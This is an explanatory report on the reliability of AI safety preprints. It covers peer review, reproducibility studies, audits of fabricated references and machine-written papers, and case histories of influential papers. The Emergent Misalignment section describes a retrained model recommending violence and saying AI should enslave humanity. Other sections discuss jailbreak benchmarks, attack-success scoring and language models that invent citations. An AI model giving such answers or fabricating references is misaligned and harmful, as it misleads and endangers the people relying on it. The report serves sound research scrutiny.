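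The gap could matter less than this suggests. If journals rejected the other 30 papers because they were dull, those papers might be as accurate as the rest, and rejecting them would not have improved reliability.

Carneiro and colleagues have a little evidence on this point from a sample of 76 preprints that partly overlapped with the 56. Journals had published 57 of them by the end of 2018, and even as preprints those 57 had scored 7.7 points higher for reporting than the other 19. That difference is larger than the 4.7 points that papers gained between preprint and publication, so selection may matter more than revision. But 19 papers is a small group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.5 and 14 points, and some of the 19 may never have been submitted to a journal.

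Brierley and colleagues studied an even narrower selection of papers. When they collected their data, journals had published only 4 per cent of the COVID-19 preprints and 3 per cent of the others, so the papers they studied had passed review unusually fast.

If a good conference later accepts an AI safety preprint, the studies from other sciences suggest that its main conclusion will probably survive. Those studies left out preprints without a published version, so they don't show how reliable a preprint is if it has been online for three years and still has none.

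### Can other people reproduce the results?

Reproducing a result means repeating the work and checking whether it comes out the same. This is a better guide to reliability than a reviewer's opinion, but a reproducible result can still be misleading if, for instance, the test doesn't measure what its authors think it does.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote his own code and excluded any paper whose official code he had seen before succeeding. He normally counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75 per cent of its claims with that code. By that standard, he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

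Raff also recorded the type of venue for each paper, such as journal, conference, workshop or technical report (usually unreviewed). Success was not clearly related to venue type (p = 0.631). If type made no difference, a sample like this would still show differences at least as large about 63 per cent of the time. The particular journal or conference made no clear difference either (p = 0.342).

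This result does not prove that unreviewed papers are just as reproducible. A test can miss a real difference if some categories contain few papers, and Raff chose papers out of personal interest, which probably excluded obviously bad ones. Raff also used the latest version of each paper, so the technical reports in the sample were those that had not moved on to a conference or journal. The study therefore cannot show whether review had improved the papers that did.

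Several other features did have a clear statistical link with success. Papers were more likely to pass if Raff needed fewer readings to understand them, if they gave their settings in full, and if the authors answered emails. Knowing these things about an AI safety paper may be more useful to a reader than knowing the name of the conference.

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a programme to improve the reproducibility of its papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the programme's code submission policy, its checklist for authors, and a challenge in which community members tried to reproduce papers. The 2021 version of the checklist included a question about how much computing the experiments had used.

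Salunkhe and colleagues examined 687 peer-reviewed papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 77 per cent had released code that anyone could open. They then asked AI agents (language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks) to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers. The agents did better when authors had released more material, including the trained model.

| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
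|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

The other 10 per cent of papers either had no experiments to reproduce or depended on material the team couldn't get. The best agent overall reproduced 27 of the 100 results.

The other 73 papers may still be right, and the figure of 27 is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The team tested four models, none of them among the most capable available in 2026, and each had only one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used on average 29 per cent of the computing time allowed. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent's main mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Raff, who could spend years on a paper, succeeded far more often without the authors' code than these agents did, although many of Raff's papers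 were older and simpler.

Only 20 of the 100 papers directly stated how much computing the chosen experiment required. The team needed this figure to set a budget for each attempt, so they had to work it out for the other 80. Reviewers had accepted those papers without it, even though the conference had been asking for such details for years.

Salunkhe and colleagues included no unreviewed preprints, so their results can't show whether reviewed papers do better. Someone could find out by running the same test on papers that a conference rejected, starting with ICLR, which publishes its rejected submissions.

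*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested whether agents could also reproduce published social science statistics without the original code. Depending on the system, they correctly identified whether an effect was positive or negative for 75 to 91 per cent of the estimates. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 per cent of the time. The agents were much less successful at reproducing a whole table or paper accurately. These papers were also already published, so this study does not compare them with preprints either.

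Reviewers seldom try to reconstruct a paper's experiments. Riehl and colleagues point out that this takes more time than volunteers have. Their tool checks whether a paper describes each step well enough for someone to repeat it. It was right 61 per cent of the time on three sets of test papers, so a reviewer could not rely on it alone.

### What review can catch

The reproduction studies do not rule out that reviewers remove many bad papers before anyone tries to reproduce them, and there are good reasons to think they remove some. NeurIPS committees found incorrect proofs and faulty methods in the 2021 experiment, and papers that scored low in 2014 tended to be less influential. A preprint may go online without any independent check for such errors, since arXiv's moderators do not check methods and Zenodo's software screens mainly for spam.

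Review can also make authors more careful about their claims. Brierley and colleagues found that some conclusions were worded more cautiously in the published abstract than in the preprint, and published COVID-19 papers often had larger samples or more statistical tests than their preprints. But conclusions in other abstracts were worded more confidently after publication.

In AI, readers can often see reviewers' objections. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and ICLR publishes the reviews of all submissions, including those it rejects. An AI safety preprint with no published version may therefore have detailed public reviews that explain why. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 75 per cent of researchers said that public reviews or comments sometimes helped them with papers they had neither written nor reviewed, and 48 per cent felt more motivated to write a good review if it might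 become public. Public reviews are much less common in biology and medicine. Journals had published reviews for only 3 per cent of the COVID-19 papers Brierley studied and 12 per cent of the papers on other subjects.

Public reviewing may slightly improve the quality of reviews. Rao and colleagues had an AI system assess 4,244 reviews and found that those from ICLR 2023 were about 6.5 per cent more correct than those from NeurIPS 2022, which makes less of its reviewing public. The two conferences differ in other ways, so openness may not explain the difference.

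### Could readers do the job instead?

*Publishing Without Journals* (Lorig, 2026) argues that peer review before publication is so slow, costly and unreliable that science would do better without it. Authors would instead post papers in an open archive, and other researchers would comment and vote on them.

Besides the NeurIPS experiments, Lorig cites a 1982 test by two psychologists, Peters and Ceci. They took 12 articles that leading psychology journals had published, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented ones, and resubmitted the articles to the same journals. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for serious flaws in their methods.

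This is good evidence of inconsistency, and perhaps of snobbery, but it's unclear which decision was wrong. If the flaws were real, the second reviewers did a better job than the first. Lorig also cites a 2017 experiment at a computing conference in which reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous people and institutions. NeurIPS and ICLR hide the names, which should reduce that bias unless reviewers look up the preprint.

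Lorig acknowledges that the plan's weak point is that few people volunteer to review. Only about 7 per cent of the preprints posted on bioRxiv and medRxiv in 2020 received even one comment within roughly seven months. A preprint that attracts no volunteers goes unreviewed, while even an obscure conference submission normally gets several readers. Useful feedback from volunteers may also be getting rarer in machine learning. About 30 per cent of authors in the 2025 survey said that comments from people other than the official reviewers had helped them improve a paper, compared with about 60 per cent in a similar survey in 2013.

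Famous preprints get more scrutiny than most because many researchers read them, use their code and build on their results. That scrutiny may test a widely used AI safety benchmark more thoroughly than three conference reviews would. But a famous preprint can still contain details that nobody has checked.

The shortage of careful readers is likely to get worse. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on problems in optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers expect a full review to take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. But they point out that peer review is supposed to be a second check, after authors have checked the work themselves, and authors who post more than they can read haven't done that.

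Some of the agents' proofs are written so that a computer can verify each step. A referee adds little assurance that the reasoning in those proofs is valid, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A computer can't verify an experiment on whether a chatbot deceives its users in the same way, so somebody has to read the transcripts or repeat the experiment.

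## How common are fabricated references and machine-written papers?

In August 2025, about one in every 250 references in new arXiv papers was probably fabricated, and the rate was rising. Fabricated references also appear in peer-reviewed papers, including a few per cent of those at some AI conferences. Nobody has a comparable figure for whole papers written by machine, because finding out whether an experiment took place is much harder than looking up a reference.

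A language model without a search tool writes references as it writes any other text, by choosing words that are likely to go together, so it may combine a real researcher, a plausible title and a famous conference into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that 14 to 95 per cent were fabricated, depending on the model. Fabrication is much rarer with tools that first retrieve real papers. Aaron Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, tested 100 references from academic search tools that do this and found that the tools almost never invent a reference, though they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

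### Counting 111 million references

The largest count is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, published in May 2026 by Zhenyue Zhao and five colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dating from January 2020 onwards, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN and PubMed Central, a free collection of biomedical journal articles.

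1. They extracted the references from each paper. For 61 per cent of arXiv papers they could read the authors' source files, and for the rest software recovered the references from the PDF.
2. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1 per cent of the references.
3. A language model removed unmatched items that were not academic works, and the team searched again for titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54 per cent unmatched.
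4. They looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited it.
5. They compared the share that was still unmatched with the share before language models were widely used, and counted the increase as fabricated.

The last step is needed because some references have always been hard to match. If 5 in every 1,000 references were unmatched in 2021 and 9 in 1,000 in 2025, the first five are assumed to be typing errors and obscure works. That leaves an estimate of four fabricated references per 1,000 in 2025, but no way to tell from these rates which four they are.

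The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022 and rose fastest from the middle of 2024. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Main fields | Peer reviewed? | Fabricated share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | Not necessarily | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | Not necessarily | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | Not necessarily | 1.91% | 767 |
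| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | Yes | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Almost two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, the reviewed collection, because it is large.

The true number could be higher, because step 4 counts a fabricated title as real if several authors have copied it, and a real title with invented authors also passes. The estimate could also be too high, because the method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If authors now cite more very recent or obscure works that the databases lack, some of those works would count as fabricated. This could affect AI safety papers, which often cite forum posts and company reports, although step 3 should remove many of these.

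Rates of fabricated references were higher in arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more such signs. This is consistent with language models having caused the rise, but it doesn't prove that a language model fabricated any particular reference.

Fabricated references were more common in papers by inexperienced authors. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62 per cent fewer earlier papers than last authors on similar papers. Small teams also had higher rates than large ones. Independent researchers and newcomers write some of the AI safety literature, so its rate could be above average, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure it separately.

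### Are preprints worse than reviewed papers?

The rate of fabricated references on SSRN was seven times the rate in PubMed Central, but peer review may not account for all of the difference. The two collections cover different fields, and social scientists and computer scientists had markedly higher rates than most other researchers. The sources of the reference data also varied between archives. The team used lists from Crossref for SSRN, and structured records produced by the archive itself for bioRxiv.

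bioRxiv is the closest match to PubMed Central, and its rate was slightly lower. That doesn't mean that review makes references worse, because PubMed Central also includes clinical medicine and many journals whose authors may never use bioRxiv. For the same reason, arXiv's 0.39 per cent is a poor guide to AI papers. It averages computer science with mathematics and physics, so the rate for AI is probably higher.

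Following the same papers through review is more informative. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references were still there. This figure would be too high if the calculation still included real works missing from the databases, since authors had no reason to delete those references. Even so, journals evidently miss most fabricated references. Xu and colleagues found a likely reason in a survey of 97 researchers, where 76.7 per cent of the reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

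arXiv's moderation had a similarly small effect. An estimated 78.8 per cent of the fabricated references in submissions passed it. Among 30,981 papers that moderators rejected, the fabricated share reached 2.2 per cent by August 2025, far above the 0.39 per cent in papers that arXiv posted. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these papers for other faults.

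### What 0.39 per cent means for one paper

The arXiv papers in the audit had about 30 references each on average. If each reference had the same chance of being fabricated, regardless of the others, the chance that a 30-reference paper contained at least one would be:

1. The chance that one reference is real is 1 − 0.0039 = 0.9961.
2. The chance that all 30 are real is 0.9961³⁰ = 0.889.
3. The chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.889 = 0.111, or about 11 per cent.

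The observed share appears to be much lower, though Zhao and colleagues report only how much it rose over the study period. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. They give no figure for the papers in between, so the total rise is somewhat more than 3.7 points.

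The calculation gives too high a figure because fabricated references tend to cluster in the same papers. Someone who pastes a list from a chatbot without checking it is likely to include several, while a careful author includes none. Among 1,000 papers with 30 references each, a rate of 0.39 per cent means 117 fabricated references. These would affect about 111 papers if they were scattered at random, but only 39 (3.9 per cent) if they came in groups of three.

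In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) examined 50 arXiv surveys of language-model research and found that 13 of the 9,012 references that could be checked (0.14 per cent) were fabricated. These were clustered in four papers, two of which contained 11 of the 13. Random scattering would have put them in about 11 papers.

Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that "few bad apples" are to blame, by which they mean that few papers have mostly fabricated reference lists. This is compatible with İlter's result, despite the apparent contradiction. İlter's two worst papers would also count as lightly affected, because only about 2 per cent of the references in each were fabricated (7 of 336 and 4 of 194).

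### Fabricated references at AI conferences

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, published in 2024 and 2025 by three leading conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software flagged references to arXiv or to the field's own archive if it could not find a similar title. The team then checked the flagged papers by hand and confirmed fabricated references in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 (0.28 per cent of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 per cent). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7 per cent.

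"Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the subject areas at EMNLP 2025 with higher shares of affected papers. This is the closest thing to a figure for AI safety, though each area has few papers. Sakai and colleagues suggest that qualified reviewers are hard to find for new areas.

They also have some evidence on whether review helps. In the February 2025 round of submissions, which fed into ACL 2025, 30.3 per cent of the submissions made public as preprints had at least one flagged reference, compared with 17.7 per cent of the papers ACL 2025 published. Review may have removed some of the affected papers, perhaps because they were weak in other ways. But most flags are false alarms, and only 16 per cent of submissions were public.

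Other studies of AI conferences give different shares because they count different things:

- Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues. The share with an invalid reference was 1.61 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024. The earlier figure includes years before ChatGPT, so some of the invalid references are probably old-fashioned human errors.
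- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 had at least two references that were likely fabricated. They also counted real works listed with substantially wrong authors.
- Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The detection company GPTZero had found them, as Fortune (2026) reported. Each paper had been through three to five reviewers, and 92 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

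The same problem affects medicine. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Their 2025 figure is only 0.2 per cent of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a rise of at least 2 percentage points in every collection. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so they would have missed any fabricated references that had neither. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers they flagged were still uncorrected.

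Authors can also pick up a fabricated reference without using a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based" ways to get round a chatbot's safety training, which other papers had cited. In another case, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar had omitted the first author of a real OpenAI paper on safe exploration in reinforcement learning, and wrong details for that paper had spread to hundreds of later citations. A bad reference shows that the author did not check the original, but it doesn't prove that a language model wrote the paper or that its results are wrong.

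### Detection tools and false alarms

The audits depend on software that can also be wrong. İlter's first version, posted in January 2026, reported that 17 per cent of the references in the 50 surveys could not be traced. After a reader asked how that number fitted with the rest of the paper, İlter redid the work and withdrew the figure in November.

The first version read the references from PDFs. Lost spaces joined DOIs to the words after them, so genuine DOIs failed, and the software treated fragments of tables as references. It found no references at all in 16 of the papers. None of the 939 references it called "phantoms" turned out to be fabricated. Anyone who cited the preprint in the spring cited a result more than 100 times too high.

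Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found mixed real and invented details. Two had the correct arXiv number of a real paper but the wrong authors and an altered title. Because the number leads to a real paper, readers also need to compare the title and authors.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr had already checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, including wrong authors, broken DOIs and fabrication.

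| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker caught nearly all the problem references but flagged half of the sound ones. False alarms matter more when fabricated references are rare. Among 1,000 arXiv references, about four would be fabricated at the August 2025 rate. If RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would catch almost all of them and wrongly flag about 500 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The real share may be higher, because the test was small and 26 of its 33 problem references came from a single document.

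Russinovich and colleagues built RefChecker and used it for their conference study. They ran a further web search for unresolved references and ignored small differences such as a wrong year, which should have removed many false alarms. The references they flagged are still only likely, not certain, to be fabricated.

Several flags in one paper are better evidence of a fabricated reference than a single flag. When Sakai and colleagues checked flagged papers by hand, they found a fabricated reference in only 5 per cent of those with one flag, compared with 61 per cent of those with four flags and all ten of those with nine or more. A tool can help a reader decide which references in an AI safety paper to look up first, but it can't establish whether they are real.

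### Papers written by machine

Early studies found machine-written papers by looking for chatbot phrases that authors had carelessly left in. In 2024, Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as a remark about its last knowledge update. They found 139 questionable papers, most in journals outside the main indexes. An author who deleted such phrases would avoid detection, and would also avoid arXiv's one-year ban.

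Good prose has also become a less useful sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) examined preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They found that complex writing used to go with a better chance of later publication, but went with a worse chance among papers that showed signs of AI help. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Ginsparg, who also worked on that study, as saying that moderators often can't recognise worthless AI-generated papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the full text.

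Such papers take very little effort to produce. According to the same post, Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI writing tool to write up an experiment he had never carried out, which took 54 seconds. Data & Society reports that Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The chatbot wrote a complete paper, with figures and references, and explained how to submit it to arXiv.

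Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, used it to analyse about 19,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. It classed 61 per cent as mostly human-written and 9 per cent as more than half AI text, and several hundred papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated. These results describe only the wording of the papers. Liang (2025) estimated how much language models had modified papers in different fields. The estimates for mathematics and the Nature journals were comparatively low, reaching 9 per cent. Papers that a model has edited are far more common than papers it has written entirely.

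### Invented authors on Zenodo

Zenodo has at least one large group of suspect papers, which Brzozowski and Chung found while studying the names that language models give to fictional experts (*The Ghost Couple*, 2026). When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 chose "Elena Vasquez" about two-thirds of the time. When asked for a pair, it put her with "Marcus Chen" in 23 per cent of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred "Aris Thorne". Real people have these names too, so a name alone doesn't prove that a paper is machine-written.

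The two researchers then searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared alongside such names, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither had an exact match in Crossref. The search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 had three features in common:

- They claimed to come from one of the two journals, which Brzozowski and Chung could not trace to any real publisher.
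- They gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite's own records show that 99 per cent of their DOIs dated from March or April 2026.
- They did not link to a publisher's DOI.

Uploads rose from one or two a month to 991 in March and 666 in April, which strongly suggests automation. (These add up to 1,657, slightly more than the stated total.) Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers had not searched for her name.

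Zenodo lets depositors enter the original date of an older paper, so someone who uploaded a real 2021 article in 2026 would create the same gap between the dates. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove deliberate backdating, although Brzozowski and Chung say it does. The case for backdating is still strong because the old dates come with untraceable journals, a sudden burst of uploads and a made-up author whose name a chatbot often produces. The evidence is more about the records than the texts, so it doesn't show exactly how much of each paper a model wrote.

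Brzozowski and Chung also don't show how common such papers are on Zenodo. They searched for only two journal titles, so they would have missed any similar group that used other titles, and they did not calculate a share of all deposits. The titles suggest materials science and computer engineering, and nothing links the group to AI safety. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the 1,655 records, but their DOIs are genuine, so any index that copies DataCite's records could include them.

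Names may soon be less useful for finding such papers. Later versions of Claude chose the name Elena Vasquez much less often. Brzozowski also told 404 Media (*The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*) that AI-generated pages containing these names are now entering the training data of all models, which will make it harder to tell which model wrote a text.

### AI help and absent research

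A paper can contain a lot of AI-generated text and still report sound research. A team might run an experiment on a model, keep the transcripts, and have a chatbot write up its notes in English. Pangram's software could class that paper as mostly AI-generated, and could class a paper with made-up results as human-written if somebody had typed every word. The two papers differ in whether the experiment took place and whether a person checked the account of it against the data.

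A statement of how the authors used AI can help a reader judge a paper. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes three studies of when Claude Opus 5 accepts false claims. According to the paper's statement, several AI systems helped with the design, checked the statistics and reviewed the paper, and ChatGPT drafted and revised the text. Bronder chose the questions, made the final decisions, reviewed the evidence and takes responsibility for the claims. The statement doesn't show that the results are right, and the systems that checked the statistics could have made mistakes. But it also says that the manuscript was compared with stored records of the experiments, and a sceptical reader should ask to see those records.

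## What became of influential AI safety papers posted without review?

Well-known AI preprints have fared very differently. Later studies confirmed the main finding of "Emergent Misalignment" by Betley and colleagues, which described a strange side effect of training. AdvBench, a benchmark by Zou and colleagues, has thousands of citations even though other researchers found faulty questions in it. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) presented a rival benchmark in *JailbreakBench* and later corrected a mistake in their paper. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology disavowed a paper by its student Aidan Toner-Rodgers on how AI affects scientific discovery.

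Toner-Rodgers's paper is about AI but not AI safety. It belongs here because people who forecast AI progress relied on it, and because its history is unusually well documented.

| Paper | First posted | Who found the faults | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emergent Misalignment" | February 2025 | Later studies confirmed the effect but found it uneven | Reviewed version in *Nature*, January 2026 |
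| AdvBench | July 2023 | Researchers building another benchmark | Still a preprint, with over 2,600 citations |
| JailbreakBench | Spring 2024 | Not stated | Authors corrected it in a later version |
| Toner-Rodgers on AI and discovery | November 2024 | A reader with relevant expertise, then MIT | Disavowed |

There is no sign that formal peer review found the faults in any of these papers.

### A surprising result that held up

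Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on code with security holes. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The team then asked both models questions unrelated to programming. According to Nature Asia, the retrained model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers about 20 per cent of the time on one set of questions, while the original model gave none. The misaligned answers included recommendations of violence and a claim that AI should enslave humanity.

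*Nature* published a reviewed version on 14 January 2026. It covers several models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the effect is not unique to OpenAI's training. According to Nature Asia, it remained unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

A later paper at ICLR 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, reproduced emergent misalignment more consistently using new training datasets. Its proposed explanation is that a model can learn to misbehave in just one task, but a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable and efficient solution, so training is more likely to settle on it.

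In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven, and that some questions drew far worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would draw bad answers from the model's internal activity before the harmful training began. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better outside it.

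These studies are good evidence that the effect exists. They give less support to the figure of 20 per cent, which comes from one model and one set of questions and so doesn't establish how often retrained models misbehave in general.

The ICLR paper also reports that experts failed to predict the result in a survey whose design was fixed in advance. A referee who judged the original preprint by how plausible its finding sounded might therefore have rejected a correct paper.

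Readers who find the preprint may not realise that *Nature* has published a version, because the title changed. The preprint is *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*, and the article is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The titles have 21 words in total and share three, so their title-matching score under Miura and Sakata's method is 0.29 (2 × 3 ÷ 21), just below the threshold of 0.3. Their program would have missed the match unless the authors had entered the journal's DOI on arXiv.

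### A benchmark with faulty questions

AdvBench is a list of more than 500 harmful requests that researchers give to a language model to measure how often it complies. Zou and colleagues released it in July 2023 with a preprint about ways to get around a model's safety training.

While preparing their own list, Chao and colleagues examined AdvBench and similar lists and found duplicate entries and requests that no model could fulfil. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which contains a version of the JailbreakBench paper, gives examples. One AdvBench item is a request for a music video promoting gun violence, which a model that only writes text cannot make. Several dozen others are all versions of a request for instructions on building a bomb.

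Duplicates can badly distort a score. If 40 of the 500 requests on a list are versions of the same one, a model that refuses everything except that request fails 40 out of 500, or 8 per cent. With the duplicates removed, the list has 461 requests and the model fails one, or 0.2 per cent. A model with a different single weakness would fail 0.2 per cent of either list, so the long list would make the first model look 40 times as dangerous as the second.

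The scoring method that came with AdvBench had a larger problem. It looks for set phrases in a model's answer and does not assess the content. Chao and colleagues tried it on 300 answers, of which 200 came from attempts to get round a model's safety training. The other 100 were answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They took the majority view of three experts as correct, and compared several automatic scorers with it. Their percentages imply that 110 of the answers were harmful and 190 were not, which gives these counts:

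| Scorer | Agreed with the experts | Harmful answers missed (of 110) | Harmless answers counted as harmful (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching, from the AdvBench paper | 56% | 10 | 122 |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | 72% | 67 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 10 | 19 |
| Llama-3-70B, with a special prompt | 91% | 6 | 22 |

Phrase matching correctly flagged 100 of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 122 others. By that count, 74 per cent of the answers were harmful, while the experts put the figure at 37 per cent.

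The error would probably be smaller on AdvBench, where nearly every request is harmful. Phrase matching may have been wrong about all 100 harmless requests, since a helpful answer to a harmless question contains no refusal. That would leave 22 false alarms among the 200 real attempts, and phrase matching would count 122 harmful answers there instead of 110. The overstatement on such attempts is at least that large and could be much larger.

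Even researchers who use a better scorer may not get comparable results. Solanke found that benchmarks calculate the "attack success rate" differently. Some count every harmful answer, some count only distinct ways of getting one, and others grade answers by severity.

Chao and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in AdvBench, because they were offering a replacement. But anyone can check their criticism by looking through the list for repeated or impossible requests. They also reused 18 AdvBench requests in their own benchmark of 100 harmful requests. Another 27 come from two other sources, and 55 are new.

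A paper that cites AdvBench can still be right, since some papers only mention the benchmark and others use their own scoring method. If two models were tested on the same questions with the same scorer, the comparison between them may still be valid even when both scores are too high. To interpret an AdvBench result, a reader needs to know who or what judged the answers.

### A correction in a footnote

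The first version of the JailbreakBench paper wrongly stated that HarmBench, a competing benchmark for harmful requests, did not include the prompts from its tests. HarmBench's team had released them on Zenodo on 26 February 2024, some weeks before JailbreakBench appeared. A later version corrects the statement in a footnote and links to the Zenodo deposit.

The mistake was small, but it favored the new benchmark, which offered an open collection of such prompts as one of its main attractions. The error would not have affected anyone who only used the data. Within two months of the first release, several other teams were using parts of JailbreakBench, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5.

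Chao and colleagues do not say how they learned of the error, so a referee, the HarmBench team or they themselves could have found it. A new arXiv version corrected it, but saved copies of the first PDF still contain the mistake.

In this case, Zenodo held the evidence but not the paper. The deposit had been public for weeks, but a team of specialists in the subject overlooked it, which is a reason to link such a deposit from its paper.

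### The paper that MIT disavowed

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment in which a large American company had supposedly introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 of its scientists, in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

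Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work to the *Wall Street Journal*, and *The Atlantic* and *Nature*'s news section covered it. A physicist who works on computational materials science wrote in a forum post, *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, that academic papers had cited it dozens of times within about five months. The physicist also wrote that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had used it in a case for expecting artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2030.

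| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late November 2024 | The paper begins to circulate |
| 24 December 2024 | Date of the first version in arXiv's record |
| Early February 2025 | MIT starts a confidential review |
| 27 March 2025 | The US Congressional Research Service publishes a report that cites the paper |
| 1 April 2025 | The president of the European Central Bank cites it in a speech |
| 16 May 2025 | MIT announces that it has no confidence in the research |

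Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists both official sources that used Toner-Rodgers's paper. One is a speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), which argued that high performers gain most when AI helps with complex work, and that inequality between workers would probably rise as a result. The speech supported this with three studies, on scientific research, running a business and investing, of which two remain without Toner-Rodgers's paper.

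Both official uses came after MIT began its review and before it announced the outcome. For more than three months, some people at MIT knew of serious doubts that researchers and officials elsewhere had no way of learning about. Confidentiality protects a student who may be innocent, but other people kept relying on the paper in the meantime.

MIT acted because readers reported problems. According to the forum post, somebody with expertise in computational materials science noticed problems and went to Acemoglu. Acemoglu and Autor then took their concerns to the university. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It cites student privacy law as the reason for not disclosing the review's findings, so the public record does not establish whether the experiment took place in any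 form.

### What the referees missed, and what anyone could have seen

Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, reports that Toner-Rodgers's website mentioned an invitation to revise and resubmit. That normally means the referees had criticisms but had not rejected the paper. Their comments are not public and may have included hard questions about the data. The blogger expects that the journal would have published the paper if it had attracted less attention, but this is a guess.

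With hindsight, the blogger found many reasons for doubt:

- Very few American companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and fewer still spread them across metals, polymers, biological materials and other specialities.
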